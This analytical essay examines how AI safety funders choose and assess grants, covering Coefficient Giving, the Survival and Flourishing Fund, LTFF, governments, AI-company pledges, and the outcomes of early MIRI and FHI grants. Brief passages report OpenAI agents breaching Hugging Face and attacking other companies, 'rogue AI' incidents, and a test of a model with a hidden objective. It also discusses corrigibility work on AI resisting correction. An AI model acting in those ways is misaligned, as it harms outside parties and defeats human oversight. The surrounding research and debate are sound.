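Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI, so a donor who paid MIRI to do it would add little. A funder can avoid this problem by using outside usefulness to judge the team rather than to choose its subject, as Karnofsky did in 2011 when he looked for impressive achievements.

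Adversarial review, in which a specialist looks for flaws, works best when the applicant can answer. A reviewer of the paper on long calculations asked why it did not use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper describes a case in which this method fails, and that the natural fix fails too. A mathematician could check whether the method fails in that case without having any opinion about AGI. But Soares wrote his replies after Open Philanthropy had decided on the grant. A second round, in which the critics said which answers satisfied them, would have separated mistakes from misunderstandings before that decision.

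More rounds of discussion would not have resolved all of the disagreement. Soares thought that the funder's advisers were more hopeful than he was about making AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought that basic research could change which kind of powerful AI comes first more easily than they believed. Once a funder has identified these two points, it can look for evidence about them instead of arguing about theorems.

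Replication is the most direct check on claims about difficulty, such as whether the results on long calculations would take days or weeks to derive. For a few thousand dollars, around 1% of the grant, Open Philanthropy could have given two students who had not seen the paper a month to work on the problem.

MIRI could fairly have objected to that test, since finding the right question can be harder than answering it. The funder could therefore give one student the exact theorem to prove and the other only the broad problem, which is how to reason about a calculation too long to finish. If the first student succeeds quickly and the second gets nowhere, the proof was easy but the question took some insight. If the second student arrives at a completely different theory that works just as well, the funder has less reason to think that MIRI's version is the one a future AI will need.

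## What criteria and procedures do funders use now?

Checks like these take time, so a funder first has to decide which problems deserve them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, chose its causes by three criteria. *Importance* is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, *neglectedness* is how little attention other donors give it, and *tractability* is whether a funder has a clear way to contribute to progress. The organisation still describes them this way in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

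### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists have turned the three criteria into a formula for the good that an extra dollar does:

good done per dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ dollars added)

The three terms measure importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The middle quantities cancel when the terms are multiplied, so the formula only splits one hard estimate into three.

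In an invented example, AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today, so solving the problem would save 80 million lives in expectation. If a 1% increase in the field's resources solved 0.01% of the problem, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation. In 2016 the organisations and projects working on AI safety had combined budgets of about $6.6 million, so a 1% increase would have cost $66,000, or about $8 per life saved.

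Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in March 2015, but Karnofsky still worried that Elon Musk's gift meant the cause was no longer neglected. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes what reassured him over the following year. His staff added money to the research competition that Musk's gift funded, then hired Daniel Dewey to survey the whole field. Karnofsky also came to expect *transformative AI* much sooner than he had before. The term means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2016 he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and called the cause an outstanding opportunity for donors.

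Open Philanthropy intended the criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability for choosing causes. It thought that applying them to every subfield, organisation and grant would be "unnecessarily unwieldy and time-consuming", and preferred to pick causes that a specialist could get to know well. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, also applies them to individual projects. According to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, trainees on the grantmaking team assess possible projects in writing against the three criteria and interview outside experts about them.

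### A field that is no longer neglected

Nobody publishes an audited total for the field, but the largest published figures give a rough one. They come from the funders and from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a forum post that collects estimates:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million |
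| Macroscopic Ventures | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $20–40 million |

These add up to about $445 million in 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2026. The 2026 figures are plans or projections, and Longview's simply doubles its growth in the first half of the year. Some of the money goes to other causes, and some may be counted twice where one funder directs another's donations, but the total leaves out governments, smaller donors and the AI companies' own safety teams.

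With annual spending at $1.5 billion, a 1% increase costs $15 million. If the other two terms in the example stay the same, saving a life now costs $1,875, more than 200 times as much as in 2016. That is still cheaper than GiveWell's $4,100 for bed nets. But if a 1% increase solved only 0.004% of the problem, saving a life would cost about $4,700, and bed nets would save more lives per dollar.

The other two terms have probably changed too. AI is far more capable than in 2016, which makes the danger more pressing, and researchers can now run experiments on the kind of system that worries them. A funder therefore can't conclude that it should leave the field just because the field has grown. But it should stop treating neglectedness as a property of AI safety in general and ask which work inside the field still lacks money. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) takes this approach,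 calling for founders to start ambitious safety projects that take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Karnofsky also named his organisation's approach to risk *hits-based giving*. The organisation accepts that most grants will fail, because a few large successes can make up for the rest. He cited the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. A portfolio with one such success and many failures would still have done very well.

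Karnofsky concluded that several sensible rules would screen out the best grants. A funder should not insist on strong evidence, since gathering it takes money and usually means that others have already found the idea. It should listen to experts but not defer to them, because a successful grant may change expert opinion. It should also accept that it can't fully justify every decision in writing. But he thought it a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with the funder, and he wanted staff to know a field deeply, to consider the damage a misguided project could do, and to avoid grants that other funders would naturally make.

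The obvious objection is that a funder who expects nine failures in ten can explain away any failure. That is true at first, but less so as the grants add up. Compare two invented funders, a good one whose grants succeed 10% of the time and a poor one whose grants succeed 2% of the time:

| Grants made | Chance of no success, good funder | Chance of no success, poor funder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
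| 50 | 0.5% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 13% |

Ten failed grants are weak evidence that a funder chooses badly, but fifty should be embarrassing. Judging a funder this way requires being able to recognise a success. Farmers could measure a wheat harvest, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented. A hits-based funder in this field therefore has to define success in advance as something visible, such as a method that AI developers adopt, and then publish how many of its grants succeed. The forum post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of the approach's actual success rate and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

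Karnofsky also wanted few people to make each decision, because compromises among many people tend to be defensible but are rarely extraordinary. Open Philanthropy did not always follow this advice. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* explains that a committee's combined judgements set the size of a two-year, $2.65 million grant. Combining judgements reduces the effect of one person's mistakes, but it also reduces the effect of one person's enthusiasm, which hits-based giving relies on.

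### Coefficient Giving

Specialist programme officers make the technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving. They assess incoming proposals and look for people to start projects they think are missing. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, required only an expression of interest as a first step and was open to individuals and organisations anywhere in the world.

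Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million. It says it puts impact before moving money when the two conflict, but growth on this scale must change how closely anyone can examine each grant. In 2016, Dewey spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda before a $500,000 grant. At the same number of hours per dollar, reviewing August's grants would have taken about 70,000 hours, or a year's work by 35 people. Coefficient Giving can avoid this workload by making much larger grants to organisations it already knows, but that leaves new and small projects to other funders.

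Coefficient Giving also closes programmes. In February 2026 it stopped taking applications for AI tools that improve forecasting, and 18 days later it announced that it was winding down its whole Forecasting Fund. It promised to evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer than planned. Willingness to end programmes is a strength in a hits-based funder, but part of the burden here fell on applicants who had written proposals for a programme that was about to end.

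### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

In the *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, Tallinn described giving seed money to capable people who wanted to reduce existential risk, and giving more if they stayed and became productive. He had supported 10 to 20 organisations and projects this way over about ten years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now organises much of his giving through a more elaborate version of this approach.

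The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts applications from charities and companies, but an individual needs a charity to sponsor the work. Trusted people called "speculators", chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers, review each application first and can approve a quick grant. Most organisations receive this money within a month of approval. A quick grant also guarantees a place in the main round, which takes six to eight months. A past grant doesn't guarantee another, and the people who judge applications change from round to round.

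In the main round, each "recommender" on a panel rates how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant. For example, a recommender might rate the first dollar for project A at 10, falling steadily to zero at $500,000, and the first dollar for project B at 6, falling steadily to zero at $300,000. By these ratings, a budget of $300,000 should be split into $250,000 for A and $50,000 for B, because the next dollar is then worth 5 for either project. Tallinn similarly rates how much he wants to rely on each recommender. A program combines all the ratings, and he can adjust the result.

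This procedure allows a few enthusiasts to fund a project that others dislike, as hits-based giving requires. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, a research group, from the three recommenders on the freedom panel and $12,000 from the six on the main panel. The freedom panel had an expected budget of $2–4 million but recommended almost $14 million. The whole round came to $34.3 million, compared with a planned $10–20 million, and roughly $29 million of it went to work on AI.

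### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which collected donations from the public, specialised in small grants. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Its managers worked part-time and spent the rest of their week doing research or running organisations, which they thought gave them better judgement than full-time grantmaking would.

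The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) decided to close it in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons, including that other funders had arrived and the managers had more useful things to do. Some of the most promising grants, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to politics, also created legal and reputational risks for the charity that housed the fund. The managers did not pass on the fund's name because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

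The replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has full-time staff and about $1 million to start with. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* tells donors to expect most grants to "return little or nothing". Grants will typically be under $150,000, and applications are always open. The fund argues for small grants on the grounds that much more money will soon enter a field with too few organisations to use it, and that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens. It promises quarterly reports that explain its grants and assess their impact, and asks donors to judge it by them.

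Donors currently have few independent evaluations of these funds. Giving What We Can, a charity that recommends where to donate, evaluates the grantmakers it relies on. In 2026 it approached eight grantmakers that work on global catastrophic risks, but only one, a nuclear weapons fund, was ready to be evaluated (Giving What We Can, *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). It had previously relied on the Long-Term Future Fund and one other fund, both of which are closing. It has decided to hold back some of its donors' money until it can complete more evaluations in 2027.

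### Governments and companies

Public funders follow procedures closer to those of ordinary science funding. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The project offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million for work on problems in a published research agenda. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) instead hires programme directors, gives each a budget and lets them choose the projects. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme funds research into mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave. The law that created ARIA explicitly allows it to support work with a high risk of failure, so a body accountable to Parliament can now practise hits-based giving.

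The largest new source of money is the AI industry. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, which would make the 5% pledge worth about $87 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI and owns part of it, committed $25 billion in 2025 to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Only part of this money will reach safety research, but even 1% of Anthropic's pledge would exceed half of the field's 2026 spending.

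### Few funders with similar beliefs

In the table of funders, Coefficient Giving accounts for almost four-fifths of the money in 2025 and about two-thirds in 2026. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp warned about this kind of dependence in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*. They argued that a small, unrepresentative group had shaped the study of existential risk around its own beliefs about technology and ethics, and that a field with so few sources of money would struggle to criticise those beliefs. They wanted more varied approaches and more democratic control.

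Funders and applicants have close social ties. When Open Philanthropy added money to the 2015 competition, it disclosed that MIRI's former director was now one of its analysts, that MIRI's current director shared a house with two other analysts, and that one applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid adviser. Ten years later, MIRI leaders Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon were two of the six recommenders on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main panel. MIRI received a recommendation of $1.6 million in that round.

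Karnofsky has defended such arrangements, arguing that if a few grants do most of the good, a rule against taking advice from friends could exclude the people who understand those grants best. He preferred to disclose the ties, look hard for opposing views and consult staff without such ties. His argument is convincing about advice but much less so about decisions, since a friend can explain a project and leave the decision to someone who doesn't know the applicant. MIRI's case is also less alarming than it looks, because the main panel accounted for only $46,000 of the recommendation and the freedom panel for the rest, and $1.4 million of the total was a promise to match other people's donations.

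Funders have tried to bring in other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's algorithm favours applicants who accept part of their money as a matching pledge, because they must then find support elsewhere. Coefficient Giving began with money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that other donors supplied more than $200 million in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. Having more donors makes the field less vulnerable to one person's change of mind, but it doesn't address Cremer and Kemp's criticism if the new donors share the existing donors' beliefs or hire the same advisers.

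In a small field, funders also depend on applicants for information. During the 2015 competition, the Future of Life Institute was raising money from Open Philanthropy while also telling it how good the proposals were. The institute's estimate, based on a poll of its reviewers, led Open Philanthropy to expect significantly more very strong proposals than it found when it read them.

### Money that depends on AI

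Some people who fund AI safety research also own stakes in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Coefficient Giving also has AI and biosecurity investments, and in October 2026 it promised future equity from them to a bed-net charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

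The worry is that such funders will avoid work that might hurt the companies, such as campaigns for strict regulation. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face. This is some evidence against the worry, but OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so the case doesn't show how a funder would treat a critic of a company it partly owns. Committing shares to charity removes the motive of personal profit, but the foundation still has a reason to want a high share price, because it would have more money for every cause it supports.

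Ownership also ties the field's budget to the stock market. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that funding would matter less after a crash, because progress in AI would probably have slowed. This is a reasonable point about the field as a whole, but it doesn't help a laboratory that has hired ten people because it was promised three years of funding.

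The field lost a large funder in 2022. In February the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, which was run by Nick Beckstead and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. In November FTX went bankrupt, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its grants. The bankruptcy estate then tried to recover money that charities had already received.

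Critics said the movement had examined its grantees more carefully than its donors. Defenders replied that professional investors had also missed the fraud, and that other funders helped the projects left without funding. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply, but it also raised its standard for new grants because it now had to cover more of the field with less money. Grantees can protect themselves by keeping a reserve and asking how a pledge is backed. If a funder holds the money for a $3 million pledge in shares and their price falls by 80%, only $600,000 is left. A careful funder would sell enough shares to cover a pledge when making it.

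### Screening for harm

A grant meant to make AI safer can also speed up AI development. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and therefore more profitable to improve. Karnofsky's advice to consider the worst plausible outcome applies here, but funders' ordinary rules can conflict with it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund normally requires grantees to release their work as open source, which lets anyone, including developers who care little about safety, check and build on it. The fund makes exceptions, such as for devices that reveal tampering and would work less well if their designs were public.

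Having many funders makes harmful projects harder to screen out. If each funder independently has a 10% chance of approving a harmful project, the project has a 41% chance of getting money when there are five funders and a 65% chance when there are ten. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*, because the most optimistic party decides for everyone. It is a drawback of the diversity that Cremer and Kemp want.

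Funders can reduce that cost by sharing what they know. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure, lets several funders consider the same applications, and the Long-Term Future Fund has moved most of its applications there. A funder that rejected a project as dangerous could leave a warning for the next funder. The warning should state a specific harm, such as that the project's technique would help someone train a stronger model, and funders should keep it separate from doubts about quality. Otherwise, all the other funders would reject a proposal that one funder merely thought odd.

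## What did the early grants achieve?

By July 2022, MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum. At GiveWell's current cost per death averted, the same money spent on bed nets would have averted about 4,000 deaths.

MIRI writes on its website that its "efforts failed to prevent the current emergency" and that human extinction is now the default outcome. Donors don't have to accept this verdict on its work, since a grant that fails at its main purpose can still produce useful ideas, trained people or a timely warning. It can also do unintended harm.

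### The mathematical agenda

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's research agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, every leading AI system is based on deep learning, and MIRI has abandoned the agenda.

MIRI added a second, more engineering-heavy programme in 2017, and in 2018 it began keeping its results private by default, as Timelines records. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it their main effort. MIRI (2024) concluded that its own alignment research and the wider field's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". That year it eliminated the team working on the older mathematical agenda. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, who had co-written one of the papers that Open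 Philanthropy's reviewers read, described losing a job at MIRI and looking for grants to continue.

MIRI and the reviewers explain this outcome differently. MIRI says that it ran out of time, while most of the advisers had doubted that solving its problems would be crucial. If MIRI is right, more money earlier might have helped. Its spending grew from $1.65 million in 2015 to between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, but this apparently didn't rescue the research. That is some evidence for the reviewers' view, though MIRI published so little of its later work that outsiders can't tell what the extra money paid for. In the discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader was still asking why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations, and hoped for "some concrete answers".

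The early groups' descriptions of problems have lasted better than their solutions. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and FHI's Stuart Armstrong published a paper on *corrigibility*, an AI's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. A year later Armstrong and Laurent Orseau studied how people could interrupt a program that learns by trial and error without teaching it to avoid interruption. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) describes both papers as part of FHI's search for ways to make advanced AI safe. Researchers still use the word "corrigibility" but have no complete solution to the problem.

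The institute's 2010 suggestion that an AI should learn human values by observing and questioning people also resembles current practice. Companies train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. But Christiano, Amodei and others developed this method at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the resemblance doesn't show that MIRI's theory helped them.

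FHI's Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that many uses of advanced AI would not need an agent with goals, and that companies would prefer to offer a collection of separate AI services. Sandberg thinks this anticipated much of what followed. The argument fits the chatbots of the early 2020s well, but less so the agents that companies have sold since.

### People, terms and organisations

FHI and MIRI were more successful at building a research field. FHI popularised "existential risk", "information hazard" (knowledge that can do harm if it spreads) and the "unilateralist's curse", and funders now use all three terms. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and existential risk, treats Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the two prominent researchers of the period when the field's vocabulary became more standard.

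FHI also trained people and started organisations. It had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years and about 40 staff just before the pandemic. Its administrator Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh became the founding executive director of the Cambridge centre. Allan Dafoe set up a governance programme at FHI in 2017, which became its largest team. The programme left Oxford in 2021 and continues as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

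Donors worried about existential risk can claim only part of the credit for this. From 2005 to 2016, FHI got 60% of its money from the James Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors, who gave about £760,000 before 2016. That was a small sum for a fifth of the funding of an institute that produced *Superintelligence*. The private money may also have mattered more than its size suggests, because other funders often wanted work on different subjects.

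In 2015, Elon Musk's gift financed a grant competition meant to bring mainstream academics into the field. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total, and MIRI also won a grant, so some of the 37 winning projects came from groups already in the field. The grant may have helped FHI open a centre for AI strategy in 2016, but Open Philanthropy soon gave FHI far more, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

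Surveys provide some evidence from outside these organisations. FHI pioneered the surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace and her colleagues continue. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more. The figure was 69% in the summer of 2022 and 70% in 2023. Almost all of the change came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the publicity that followed can't explain it. The books, conferences and grants of the previous decade may have contributed, but researchers could also see AI improving quickly in those years.

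The journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and wrote in Vox that speculation about AI was distracting the movement from poverty and animal welfare. He retracts that criticism in *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026). The attendees included Christopher Olah, who more or less founded the study of how neural networks work internally and later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who now shapes the character of Anthropic's model, Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, which has an interest in this conclusion, but the careers are publicly documented.

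Readers of the essay disputed how much difference such people had made. One defended the study of models' inner workings by citing a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden objective. Teams that could inspect the model and its training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. A sceptic answered that the test was artificial. The sceptic also thought companies would have paid for such research anyway, because customers don't want a product nobody understands. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, but they might not notice a hidden objective for years.

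### How FHI closed

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. In a statement reproduced in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* (2024), the university praised FHI's "important contribution" and called the decision difficult, but gave no reason for it.

Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation" by the bureaucracy of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Staff had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money, and in late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI did not lack money, and it never managed to spend a large part of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant, which was then the largest donation in the faculty's history.

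Sandberg also lists FHI's own mistakes. Its leaders put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how colleagues elsewhere in Oxford would receive their messages, and kept an informal structure after the institute had outgrown it. This is one side's account, and Sandberg admits it is not unbiased. But it points to a risk that reviewers could not have seen in FHI's papers, though a funder could have asked the faculty how many people it would let FHI hire before making a grant of £13.3 million.

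### The warning

MIRI shifted its main effort from research to public warning in 2023. Its leaders had lost hope in a technical solution, and the public had taken their warnings more seriously than they expected. In 2010 MIRI told donors that a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce. Now it wants governments to stop the development of more advanced AI until researchers have solved alignment, and it has drafted an international agreement for that purpose.

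Attention to the danger rose sharply that year. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium in *Time*. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. A congressman held it up in the House chamber the following January (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026). Donors responded too. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that a campaign with a $6 million target raised $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million match. Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous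 donor gave $2.9 million. Edwin Evans, one of the campaign's larger contributors, had given MIRI $7,000 in spring 2004.

It is hard to say how much of the attention MIRI and FHI caused. MIRI itself credits ChatGPT with starting the wider discussion in 2023. In discussing the renewed alarm of late 2026, MIRI mentions the resignation of Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon, a series of incidents with rogue AI, and calls from AI companies' chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. A reader of Matthews's essay pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made dangerous machines familiar long before, so the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings without any AI safety movement.

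The films don't explain everything, because their machines are mostly hostile, whereas the institute warned of indifferent ones, and because they gave politicians no policies to consider. The early groups can fairly claim to have had arguments, experts and proposals ready when ChatGPT made people curious, though they have a weaker claim to have created that curiosity.

The attention may not have helped, either. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects to the coverage of Coxon, who said on television that humanity might not exist in five years. Marcus accepts that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, but thinks that constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. Even sympathetic observers have doubts about MIRI's methods. When MIRI launched an advertising campaign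 in November 2026, rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the video never defined superintelligence or explained why it would lead to extinction. Viewers already know that extinction is bad, so an advertisement that only reminds them of that is unlikely to change many minds.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The early network also helped create the companies that now lead the race to build AGI. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders, helped connect the company with Thiel, and influenced Thiel's early AI investments. Jaan Tallinn was another early investor in DeepMind. In January 2011 Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first conference on AI, where participants received an early draft of *Superintelligence*.

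Thiel discussed DeepMind's progress with Sam Altman, and Hagey traces the 2015 founding of OpenAI, a rival to DeepMind, partly to those conversations. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, sixty times its grant to MIRI the year before, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

In 2011, Dario Amodei doubted that anyone understood the danger from advanced AI well enough to reduce it. He helped review MIRI's research in 2016 and later co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2021, he founded Anthropic with six former colleagues, including Christopher Olah, who had also advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers.

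In the *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, Tallinn said that he supported almost only non-profits, because an organisation that tries to do good and make a profit will excel at neither. He also thought that AGI companies' plans to turn basic research into a commercial advantage almost never worked. Three years later, he led Anthropic's first large investment round. Salon (2024) argues that he played "a crucial role in sparking and fueling" the race to build AGI, despite his fear of it.

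This network may also have increased the danger in ways other than introductions and investments. Describing superintelligence as the most powerful technology in history will attract some people who want to build it. Each new company also gave the others a competitor. FHI's own researchers had warned about this when Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a winner-takes-all race and showed that it can push developers to favour haste over caution. Safety research may also have sped up AI development, and a commenter on Matthews's essay gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of beneficial work that may have had this effect.

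However, the leaders of these companies have taken the danger more seriously than most executives would. They signed the 2023 statement, they employ many of the researchers who work on alignment, and some of them have called for a slowdown. When Anthropic found in early 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, it started a project to help prevent a cybersecurity crisis.

But this caution has been uneven. OpenAI created a team in 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, then broke it up and moved its seven members to other teams, as reported in Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet and attacked other companies. Yudkowsky and colleagues, who are hostile to OpenAI, complain that it admitted this only at the end of July and that its first account understated how serious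 the attacks were.

It is also unclear how much more slowly AI would have developed without the network. Google was investing heavily in deep learning before it bought DeepMind, and its researchers invented the transformer. The network's influence is easier to see in the decision to train ever larger language models, since Amodei helped lead that work at OpenAI. A competitor would probably have tried the same thing, but perhaps a year or several years later.

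Nobody has the numbers needed to tell even whether the network raised or lowered the risk of catastrophe overall. Suppose it brought AGI forward by two years, and more careful companies cut the risk by 3 percentage points. The network then lowered the risk by 1 point if each lost year of preparation adds 1 point, but raised it by 1 point if each lost year adds 2.

Another of Matthews's readers argued that the connection would do good in a different way, through the charitable pledges of Anthropic's co-founders. The reader estimated these pledges at $37.8 billion, almost ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever paid out, and expected much of the money to go to causes such as global health. These donations could become the largest measurable result of the early concern about AI. They would not show that the donors of 2005 were right about how to reduce the danger, and they would not make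 up for a catastrophe if the companies caused one.

### What hindsight cannot settle

Matthews concludes that the people who worried about AI in 2015 deserve much more trust, and they do on the pace of AI. But a donor to the Singularity Institute in 2011 was also betting that research could help, that this team could do it, and that nobody else would have done it in time. AI's rapid progress since then makes the danger more credible, but it doesn't show that the donor was right about any of these, and MIRI says that its research did not succeed.

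People also tend to remember the successes. Matthews admits to not remembering everyone at the 2015 conference, and the names that came to mind were, unsurprisingly, those of people who became influential. Others there may have spent ten years on research that led nowhere. Matthews does mention one group of futurists, the Extropians, whose speculation went badly wrong. Yudkowsky posted his plan of 2000 on their mailing list, along with his hope of reaching the Singularity by 2010. A fair measure of this circle's forecasting record would count those predictions as well as the ones that came true.

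Humanity's survival so far is almost no evidence of whether the early grants worked. Suppose a research programme cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2026 from 2% to 1.9%. That would save eight million lives in expectation, but it would raise the chance of survival only from 98% to 98.1%. A donor who thought there was a 50% chance that the programme had worked should raise that estimate only to 50.03% if everyone is still alive at the end of the year.

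MIRI's verdict of failure has a similar weakness, because it depends on a forecast. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks humanity is more likely than not to have less than ten years left. Someone who shares that view will consider 25 years of work a failure, while someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% could think that the field has done well, or that it was never needed. Admissions of failure are usually more believable than claims of success, but MIRI's admission is also part of its argument for a halt, a cause it now raises money for.

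Better evidence is available on whether the grants drew people into AI safety research. A researcher could compare the winners of the 2015 competition with the applicants who narrowly missed out, and check what share of each group was still working on AI safety five and ten years later. If the shares are similar, the grants probably recruited few people who would not have joined the field anyway. If a much larger share of the winners stayed, the grants helped build the field, though the comparison could not show whether the winners' research made AI safer.
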